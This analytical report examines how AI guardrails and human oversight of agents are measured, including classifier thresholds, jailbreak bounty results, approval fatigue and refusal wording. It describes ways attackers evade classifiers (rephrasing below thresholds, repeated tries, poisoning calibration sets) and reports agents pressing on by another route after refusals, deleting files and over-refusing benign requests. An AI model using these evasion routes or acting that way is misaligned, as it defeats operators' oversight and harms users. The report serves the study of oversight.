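| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 55,070 | 1,521 |
| No moderation | 0% | 100% | 100,000 | 1,000 |

If a miss counts as 1,000 times worse than a wrongful block, Gemma narrowly has the lowest weighted error when 1% of requests are harmful. When 0.01% are, its weighted error is nearly three times that of not moderating, and only GPT-4.1-mini does better than no moderation. Hu's harmless items include many designed to look dangerous, so these models would probably do better on ordinary traffic, and they could also do better at other thresholds. Even with misses weighted this heavily, a guardrail can do more harm than good if it blocks enough harmless requests.

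Thresholds go out of date as well. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, it flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model it monitored. Updating the model can have a similar effect. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a newer version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test, so an operator that monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem.

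Resetting the threshold on a stored set of harmless prompts brought the rate back to 1% in all nine tests of the first batch, without new labels. But the stored set needs protection from tampering. Shire and Kim found that if an attacker could tamper with 1% of a 1,000-prompt set, the reset guardrail would flag less than 2% of harmful prompts.

Attackers undermine the rule more directly by changing their requests until one scores below the threshold. The requests that get through are then more dangerous than their scores indicate, because the operator calibrated those scores on people who weren't trying to evade the guardrail. Attackers can also try again. If a guardrail catches 95% of harmful attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 14 tries and 92% after 50. Real attempts aren't independent, but an operator should still consider a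 user's whole history of flags as well as the latest score.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic has not published a cost ratio for its classifiers, but its "safety margin" follows the same reasoning. The company sets the threshold low enough that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block two of these: prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that can serve attack or defence, such as penetration testing. They aim to allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group is low-risk work that tends to be defensive, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks "a large fraction" of them so that fewer high-risk requests get through.

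The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that makes a request look slightly safer than it is may only unlock something inside the margin, which was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says this is what happened with the bypass that Amazon researchers found in June. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. By that reasoning, the miss did very little harm, but the US government's export controls suggest that the government considered it much more serious, at least at first.

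This argument for a margin is convincing for small errors in the score. But a margin doesn't help against a jailbreak that makes a plainly dangerous request look harmless, because the request would pass at almost any practical threshold. The argument also gives no basis for choosing the size of the margin. Anthropic hasn't published recall and false-positive rates with and without the larger margin it chose for Fable 5, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the extra blocking prevented.

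A better classifier can need a smaller margin. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August, it said the new version was better at distinguishing harmless questions from dual-use ones. If so, retraining gave the company a better tradeoff curve, which can reduce wrongful blocks without adding misses. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced wrongful blocks, but it would have added misses.

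### Screening in two stages

A strict guardrail can be less disruptive if its first flag triggers a closer check instead of a block. Anthropic developed this approach for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on synthetic examples based on rules about allowed and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the original system cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to computing costs. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but this increase was not statistically significant.

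*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors, all for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The simplest replaces the separate input and output checks with a single "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer together with the request. It was harder to get around but used 50% more compute than the team's version of the older system.

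The next version ran all traffic through a classifier that used less compute, and sent only what it flagged to a second classifier that used more. The team set the second classifier's threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They set the first classifier's threshold much lower, so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the second.

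The saving is easy to calculate. The cheap classifier costs about a third as much as the expensive one, so the cost per exchange, compared with running the expensive one on everything, is

1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.43

The cheap classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the team's own figure. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, partly because the team also used newer models and more efficient software.

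The final version replaced the low-compute first classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the protected model already produces. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combined their scores to make the decision. In a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

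| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, as rebuilt by the team | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final version would add roughly 1% more computation if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. It also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The evidence for so large a drop is weak, because the 0.38% was a noisy estimate from a small sample, and the team's rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The drop from that figure is about a third, and the final version refused slightly more than the two before it. The systems also ran on different models and at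 different times, so even these smaller differences may not come from the design. The reduction in computation is much larger than the reduction in refusals and better supported.

Anthropic's article calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The 0.05% is therefore an upper limit on the false-positive rate.

As with PGuard's second check, anything the first stage lets through never reaches the second, so the first threshold has to be very low. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, overall recall is 93%.

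### How much can two successful attacks tell us?

The refusal rates don't show how much harm the systems stop. To measure this, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to break each system. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single method got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The intervals below are calculated from their counts, treating each discovery as an independent rare event.

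| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate is less than half the older design's, but the data are compatible with anything from twice the older design's rate to one-nineteenth of it. If both systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. An experiment would need roughly 2.5 million queries on each system to have a good chance of confirming that the exchange classifier halves the rate.

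The evidence of improvement is somewhat stronger when the three newer systems are combined. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result at least that favourable would occur by chance only about 4% of the time if nothing had improved. But the team changed the rewards and half of the questions for the last two systems, and the older design protected a different model from the others. The queries also aren't independent, since one person may use thousands of them to develop a single idea.

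Time spent is a useful second measure. On the older design, four methods got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours of work each. On the exchange classifier, only one method did, after 100 hours. This is encouraging, but the 100-hour figure comes from a single case.

Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 queries also doesn't mean that the guardrail missed one harmful request in 198,000, because people can reuse a working method many times. The original system, for example, stopped over 95% of synthetic attacks, but in a week-long public challenge in February 2025, one of 339 participants found a method that worked on all eight questions. The paid testers found no such method for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts working outside the bounty programme did.

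### Why the trade-off can disappear across models

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models and found almost no relationship between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they answered harmful ones. On OR-Bench, the correlation was −0.032, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 no relationship. This differs from the trade-off one might expect if a lower threshold means fewer misses and more wrongful blocks. Four of the models show the range of combinations.

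| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

This is consistent with the trade-off within a single guardrail, because each model contributes one point from its own curve, and some models have better curves than others. Suppose one model can either refuse 2% of harmless prompts and answer 10% of harmful ones, or refuse 8% and answer 4%. A better model can either refuse 1% and answer 3%, or refuse 4% and answer 1%. Both face a trade-off, but the better model at its lenient setting refuses fewer harmless prompts and answers fewer harmful ones than the worse model at its strict setting. Across many models, differences in quality can hide the trade-off completely.

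Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about how it handles harmful prompts. That conclusion is too strong because they tested only 21 models, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. The result also depends heavily on Airavata, which did badly on both measures. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.40, a moderate trade-off, though the interval still just includes zero. Hu also found that models with fewer false alarms tended to miss more, but compared only a handful of models.

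Errors in the labels may have weakened the correlation further, because noise in either measure tends to pull a correlation towards zero. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges. Across the 21 models tested, the two judges' measurements of over-refusal correlated at 0.990, but their measurements of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356.

The audit shows that a high refusal rate does not guarantee safety, since Airavata refused two fifths of harmless prompts and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones. A model's average refusal rate can also hide large differences between topics. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. An operator that sets one threshold for everyone should therefore check the false-positive rate separately for each group of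 users and subjects.

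## How often do people step in, and do they catch what matters?

Operators can also leave a decision to a person. An agent may stop and ask for permission, or someone watching it may step in unprompted. Companies often combine both in a single intervention rate, which is hard to interpret without separate counts for each.

### Four events and their denominators

| Event | What happens | Rate |
|---|---|---|
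| Approval request | The system stops and asks before acting | Requests ÷ actions attempted |
| Refusal | The person says no to a request | Refusals ÷ requests |
| Unprompted interruption | The person stops or corrects a system that didn't ask | Interrupted turns ÷ all turns, or interruptions ÷ hours of agent work |
| Takeover | The person finishes the task instead | Tasks taken over ÷ tasks started |

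Each denominator is the number of chances the event had to happen. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

Suppose a company's coding agent attempts 40,000 actions in a week, over 4,000 turns and 200 sessions, each with one task. It asks for approval 6,000 times (a request rate of 15%). Staff refuse 180 of the requests (a refusal rate of 3%), interrupt 240 turns (an interruption rate of 6%) and take over 20 sessions (a takeover rate of 10%). The company could publish a figure of 32 "human interventions per session" by counting all these events, or 2.2 by leaving out the requests.

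The request rate depends heavily on product settings. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Manual mode requests approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, but recent versions start in auto mode. A team that updates the software could see its request rate fall sharply even though the agent and staff are the same.

Refusals also need to be counted carefully, because one objection can produce several of them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set. A log should therefore group refusals that concern the same goal and record whether the agent reached that goal anyway.

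### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on the company's models. More experienced Claude Code users used automatic approval more often and also interrupted more often.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
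| Turns interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic thinks new users rarely interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the move to auto-approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If interruption rates in each mode were the same at every level of experience, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others to produce these totals, assuming sessions in both modes have the same number of turns. A gap that large seems unlikely. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

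The experienced group may also have been different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

The per-turn interruption rate also doesn't account for the length of turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. If experienced users' turns were 80% longer on average, their interruption rate of 9% of turns would be the same per minute of work as new users' 5%.

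Few of these interruptions seem to have been about safety. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but an interruption rate of 9% doesn't mean that 9% of turns were unsafe.

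Claude also stopped to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Only 11% of these stops were to get approval or confirmation, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. Counting every question as a safety check would inflate the rate of approval requests several times over.

Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Success would probably not have risen if staff had merely stopped paying attention, so improvements in Claude likely explain part of the drop in interventions. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and an agent can complete its task while deleting something it shouldn't have.

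### Reliable system or inattentive person?

A low intervention rate can come from a system that rarely needs stopping or from people who rarely notice when it does. Let b be the share of actions that someone should stop, c the share of those that people do stop, and w the share of acceptable actions that they stop needlessly. Then

intervention rate = bc + (1 − b)w

The two teams below have the same rate over 10,000 actions.

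| | Reliable agent, attentive staff | Unreliable agent, inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that someone should stop | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stopped correctly | 90 | 90 |
| Stopped needlessly | 10 | 10 |
| Intervention rate | 1% | 1% |
| Bad actions that went ahead | 10 | 910 |

An operator that logs only interventions can't tell which team it has. It also needs to estimate the catch rate, c, which is the human equivalent of a guardrail's recall. It can do this the same way it would estimate recall, by planting known cases or reviewing a sample of what people approved.

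Attentive people may also approve a bad action because the prompt gives them too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

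The same paper analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (a few cases involved both). Some users had turned the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. Sessions without prompts record no refusals because users are never asked to approve an action.

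Even a long record of approvals is weak evidence that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

A low request rate is just as ambiguous when the agent decides whether to ask, because it may rarely ask either from overconfidence or because it is usually right. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which tests when language models hand decisions to people, points out that an agent must recognise when it is likely to be wrong and weigh the consequences of an error against the time a person would spend on the decision.

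### Why California gave up on disengagement reports

Self-driving cars had a version of this problem years before coding agents did. From 2014, California required companies testing them to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or other concern. These takeovers are called disengagements. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

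Miles are a reasonable denominator because a car that drives further has more chances to go wrong, but the figures still aren't easy to interpret. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used them to criticise the self-driving company Nuro, whose distance per disengagement fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 (103 disengagements in 210,544 miles) to 646 miles in 2025 (244 in 157,561 miles).

The rate per mile more than tripled, which is too large a change to be due to chance. But the totals can't show whether the software got worse, the company tested on more difficult roads or its drivers became more cautious. A company could also improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous.

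Differences between companies are even harder to interpret, and the California DMV says the reports aren't designed for comparing companies. The reports leave out driving under deployment permits, on private roads and in other states. If a company moves its most dependable service from testing to deployment, the reports no longer include those miles, and its disengagement rate may rise.

California adopted new rules in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones, and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies will instead report takeovers prompted by a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. The new metrics also include hard braking and immobilised vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations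 Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

The narrower count of takeovers still depends on the driver, since a failure that nobody notices produces no takeover. Hard braking is also useful to measure because the vehicle's deceleration can reveal it. An operator of coding agents could similarly record a reason for every interruption and count events that don't depend on a person's attention, such as restored files and reversed changes.

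### Hand-offs from customer-service bots

In customer service, a takeover usually means that a bot hands the conversation to a member of staff. Companies generally want few hand-offs and often report the opposite, the share of conversations the bot resolved.

That share can change without any change in the conversations. In *Update to Fin performance metrics*, Sher explains how the software company Intercom redefined the measures for its customer-service agent, Fin, in mid-2026. In one example, a business has 1,000 conversations, of which Fin is active in 750, has the opportunity to answer in 500 and resolves 250.

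| Measure | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate | 250 ÷ 750 = 33% | 250 ÷ 500 = 50% |
| Automation rate | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% |

The new resolution rate is a fairer measure of how Fin does when it gets to answer, but the automation rate is more useful for planning staffing. Intercom gives an average resolution rate of 67%, but that excludes conversations in which Fin took no part, so its customers' staff may handle more than a third of all conversations.

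A conversation "resolved by the bot" may still have involved a person. According to Dawn P, in *Fin AI Agent Automation Rate*, a member of staff can review or add to Fin's reply, and the conversation still counts as Fin's resolution if Fin sends the reply. Another common measure, the containment rate, is the share of conversations that end without a hand-off. According to Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, it counts customers who gave up along with those who were satisfied.

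A bot's escalation message is also not the same thing as a hand-off. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of Airbnb's support assistant, in which one model makes the decisions and a smaller one writes the replies. In a live test on a small share of traffic, "hard" escalation replies fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and "soft" ones from 9.56% to 2.49%. Someone counting only these replies would have expected a large saving in staff time, but the volume of actual hand-offs stayed roughly the same. The share of customers who solved their problem without staff rose by an estimated 5.1 percentage points, but the interval runs from −2 to +12, so the true change could be zero.

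Alibaba's field experiment recorded who or what triggered each takeover, a detail that few published figures include. Human workers supervised 11,069 chats that an AI agent handled in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* compares these chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

| What triggered the takeover | Share of chats | Change in rating (five-point scale) | Change in repeat contacts within a week |
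|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: problem beyond the AI | 44.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm: customer frustrated or doubtful | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Supervisor's own decision | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −0.86 | No clear change |

People took control of 65% of the chats, but fewer than one in five of those takeovers was unprompted. An operator that counted only unprompted takeovers would report a takeover rate of 12.3%.

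The chats without a takeover went much faster, and their customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Yet those customers gave ratings almost as poor as the frustrated group did. The absence of a takeover was therefore a reasonable indicator that the problem was solved, but a poor one of whether the customer was satisfied.

Takeovers that supervisors initiated came earlier than those the algorithm triggered in response to frustration, and had better results. Earlier intervention may well have helped, but nobody randomised its timing, and supervisors may have chosen chats that were easier to rescue.

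Operators can learn more by checking whether each hand-off was necessary. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for a bot that questions customers and routes them to the right team. For hand-offs, precision is the share that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary hand-offs that took place. A bot that hands off 20% of its chats could score high or low on either measure.

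### An experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands

Anthropic measured the catch rate for coding agents directly and published the results in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default for many Claude Code users. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

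The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
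| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either one could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. Adding the person to the classifier raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, while adding the classifier to the person raises it from 13.6% to 89.6%.

People added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They blocked 14.6% of the commands the classifier caught but only 5.2% of those it missed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If their errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6, and the combined catch rate would still have been only 90.5%.

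Human reviewers might catch a larger share if they saw only the few actions that a classifier flagged as doubtful, with an explanation of the risk. The experiment didn't test this, and its testers answered ordinary prompts one after another.

### How much of this is approval fatigue?

Approval fatigue means people stop paying close attention after approving many requests. In the experiment, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

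Fatigue would produce this result, but the groups may also differ in other ways. For example, people who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth sooner and may have been less careful from the beginning. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate. If everyone had done as well as testers did early in a session, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and still missed 83%.

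People seem to seldom object to individual commands in ordinary use. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Growing fatigue could explain the rise, but so could a better agent or a change in who still saw the prompts. By June, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

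When Claude presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That seems right, since plans are easier to understand than code and come up less often. But users may also reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the higher rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean they are 13 times better at catching danger in plans.

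Neither refusal rate measures how often people catch dangerous commands. A product could double its refusal rate by annoying its users, without making anyone safer. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and people refuse 3% of all prompts and 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Only about one refusal in 220 would then concern a dangerous command.

### How far do the results apply?

The gap between 143 and 937 is far too large to be due to sampling chance. The 95% interval for the human catch rate is about 12% to 16%. The doubts are about what the experiment represents and what it left out.

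Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer one result, though a vendor collected the testers' decisions, which lessens that concern. Anthropic hasn't published the commands, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous they looked or how many were nearly identical.

The testers were also working outside their own projects, so they had no database or unpublished code to lose, which may have made them less careful than a developer at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted command was out of place in the task, which should have made it easier to notice. It isn't clear which effect was stronger.

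Each tester saw one planted command, which kept the danger rare, as it is in real work, and gave testers no chance to learn to expect another. But with only one command per person, it's impossible to tell whether a few testers were consistently careful or everyone was careful occasionally. If 14% of reviewers catch nearly everything, an operator could assign them to the riskiest actions, but that wouldn't help if every reviewer catches 14% of dangerous commands.

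The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the result has to be read alongside auto mode's false-positive rate, which Anthropic measured separately. The developer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that 11% of the commands would still have got through.

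Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session involved and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database.

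These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in all sessions. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode.

| | All sessions | Flagged | Serious harm among flagged | Flagged serious harm per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 63 (6.3%) | 63 |
| Auto mode | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 72 (2.4%) | 72 |

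Auto mode would look better among flagged sessions and slightly worse overall. If the pipeline flagged manual sessions more often, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than in the published figures. To settle this, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode and how much harm it missed. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

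The experiment is much better evidence than this comparison. It supports the claim that routinely approving individual commands catches little, but it doesn't show precisely how much safer auto mode is in practice.

### An independent test with everyday tasks

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest test, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), studied people without a software background. Each of 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. Of the assistant's 18 scripted actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond them.

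The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model had allowed eight actions in advance and passed the other ten to the participant. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
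| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the out-of-scope ones, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. Several differences between the settings could explain this. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third concerned something the user hadn't asked for, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

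Out-of-scope actions also aren't necessarily dangerous. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, the group blocked 68% of out-of-scope actions.

Yan's figures also show how many refusals were justified, which Anthropic's don't. The first group completed 94.1% of the 374 necessary actions, so it refused 22. It also refused 142 of the 238 out-of-scope actions. Overall, it refused 27% of actions, and 87% of those refusals were correct in the sense that the action went beyond the task.

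In this study, screening by the model gave people fewer and more suspicious requests to judge, but didn't improve their catch rate. The model passed all seven out-of-scope actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them even though they had more time per request, about 12 seconds compared with 8 in the first group.

Standing rules did worst, mainly because people avoided making firm ones. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 out-of-scope actions that the assistant asked about. Those approvals accounted for most of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead in this group. Yan estimates that the rules group blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that approved everything (interval 8 to 32). The groups weren't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone.

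An operator can measure how well its own reviewers do by planting harmless prompts that look dangerous, as Anthropic's vendor did. It can't infer this from catch rates of 14% and 60% in two such different settings. If reviewers caught 28 of 200 planted prompts, the catch rate would be 14%, with an interval from about 10% to 20%.

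## How well does a chatbot respond after a refusal or a mistake?

When a guardrail blocks a request, the user still gets a reply, which can help them, mislead them or leave them stuck. What counts as a good reply depends on whether the block was right, the block was wrong, or the chatbot has already given a bad answer.

| What happened | What a good reply does | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct block | Declines clearly and helps with any safe part of the request | Safety first, then how useful the rest is |
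| False block | Acknowledges the misreading and answers the question | Whether the user gets what they asked for, and with how much extra effort |
| Harmful or wrong answer | Identifies the error, corrects it and helps limit the damage | Whether the correction is right and arrives in time |

A single average score for how well a chatbot responds after a refusal or a mistake would mean little, because different situations need different replies. If the chatbot wrongly refuses to write a port-scanning script for a network administrator, the administrator still needs the script. If someone asks for a colleague's passwords, the chatbot should refuse, though it could explain how to recover one's own lost password. If a script the chatbot wrote took a server offline, the administrator needs to know what broke and how to undo it. A polite refusal with a safe alternative is a good reply only to the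 request for passwords.

### How people rate five kinds of reply

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the US to rate eight chatbot replies each, or 3,840 in total. Participants read each question and imagined asking it with a benign or malicious motive. For example, they imagined wanting to make fire without matches, either for a camping trip or to destroy evidence of a crime. GPT-4o wrote five kinds of reply to each question in advance.

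The table adds each published effect to the baseline for full compliance. All scales run from 1 to 7.

| Reply | What it does | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers completely | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable detail | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
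| Explanation | Declines and gives a reason | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Zheng and colleagues found that direct refusals scored 3.7 points lower on helpfulness than full answers, and partial compliance scored 1.4 points lower. Giving a reason helped mostly with transparency. Nine language models seldom used partial compliance, and the reward models used to train chatbots often ranked it last among the refusals.

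These ratings can't serve as a safety score, because people preferred full compliance even when they imagined a malicious motive. The questions were also mild, such as "How do vaccines work?", and the researchers checked that no reply contained anything harmful. The results therefore apply better to borderline questions than to requests for a weapon.

Partial compliance had the best transparency rating of the four refusals, even though it was the only one designed to hide that it was a refusal. It gave a vague answer without mentioning that anything was missing. People can evidently find a reply open when it isn't, so someone who knows what the chatbot withheld has to judge its honesty. A chatbot could give the same general information and say that it is leaving out the details. The study didn't test that version, and it might lose some of partial compliance's advantage in ratings.

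### Are wrongful refusals worse for the user?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with benign ones. Their published regression doesn't support this. Half the participants had a guardrail that refused only malicious requests, and the rest had one that refused only benign requests. The regression has separate terms for the motive, the reply, the combination of the two, and the guardrail. But the motive and the reply together determine the guardrail, so the regression can't separate these effects, and the individual coefficients are arbitrary.

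Adding the terms that apply in each case still gives the drop in satisfaction relative to a benign request answered in full.

| Reply | Benign request (false block) | Malicious request (correct block) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.9 | −3.3 |
| Explanation | −3.2 | −2.5 |
| Redirection | −3.0 | −2.8 |
| Partial compliance | −1.6 | −1.6 |

On this reading, people minded wrongful refusals more than refusals of malicious requests, or at least as much. The gap is wider for ratings of ethical appropriateness, where a direct refusal lowered the score by 3.1 points after a benign request and 2.0 after a malicious one. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these sums, and participants were playing a role, so the smaller differences may not be real. Partial compliance did best in both columns, so it is a reasonable choice when the system can't tell what the user intends.

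### How models word their refusals

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 responses from 16 models to 200 harmful prompts. They classified each response by whether the model complied, what reason it gave if it didn't, and how it phrased the refusal. They used GPT-5.5 for most of the labelling, after checking it against 100 examples labelled by people.

The models declined in 77% of cases. In 70% of those refusals they gave a moral or legal reason, such as the harm the request could do. They gave no reason in 23%, cited their own rules in 6% and cited a lack of ability in 1%. A moral reason may be fair after a correct block, but after a false one it implies that an honest user did something wrong. Citing the rules is also likely to be more accurate if a separate classifier made the decision.

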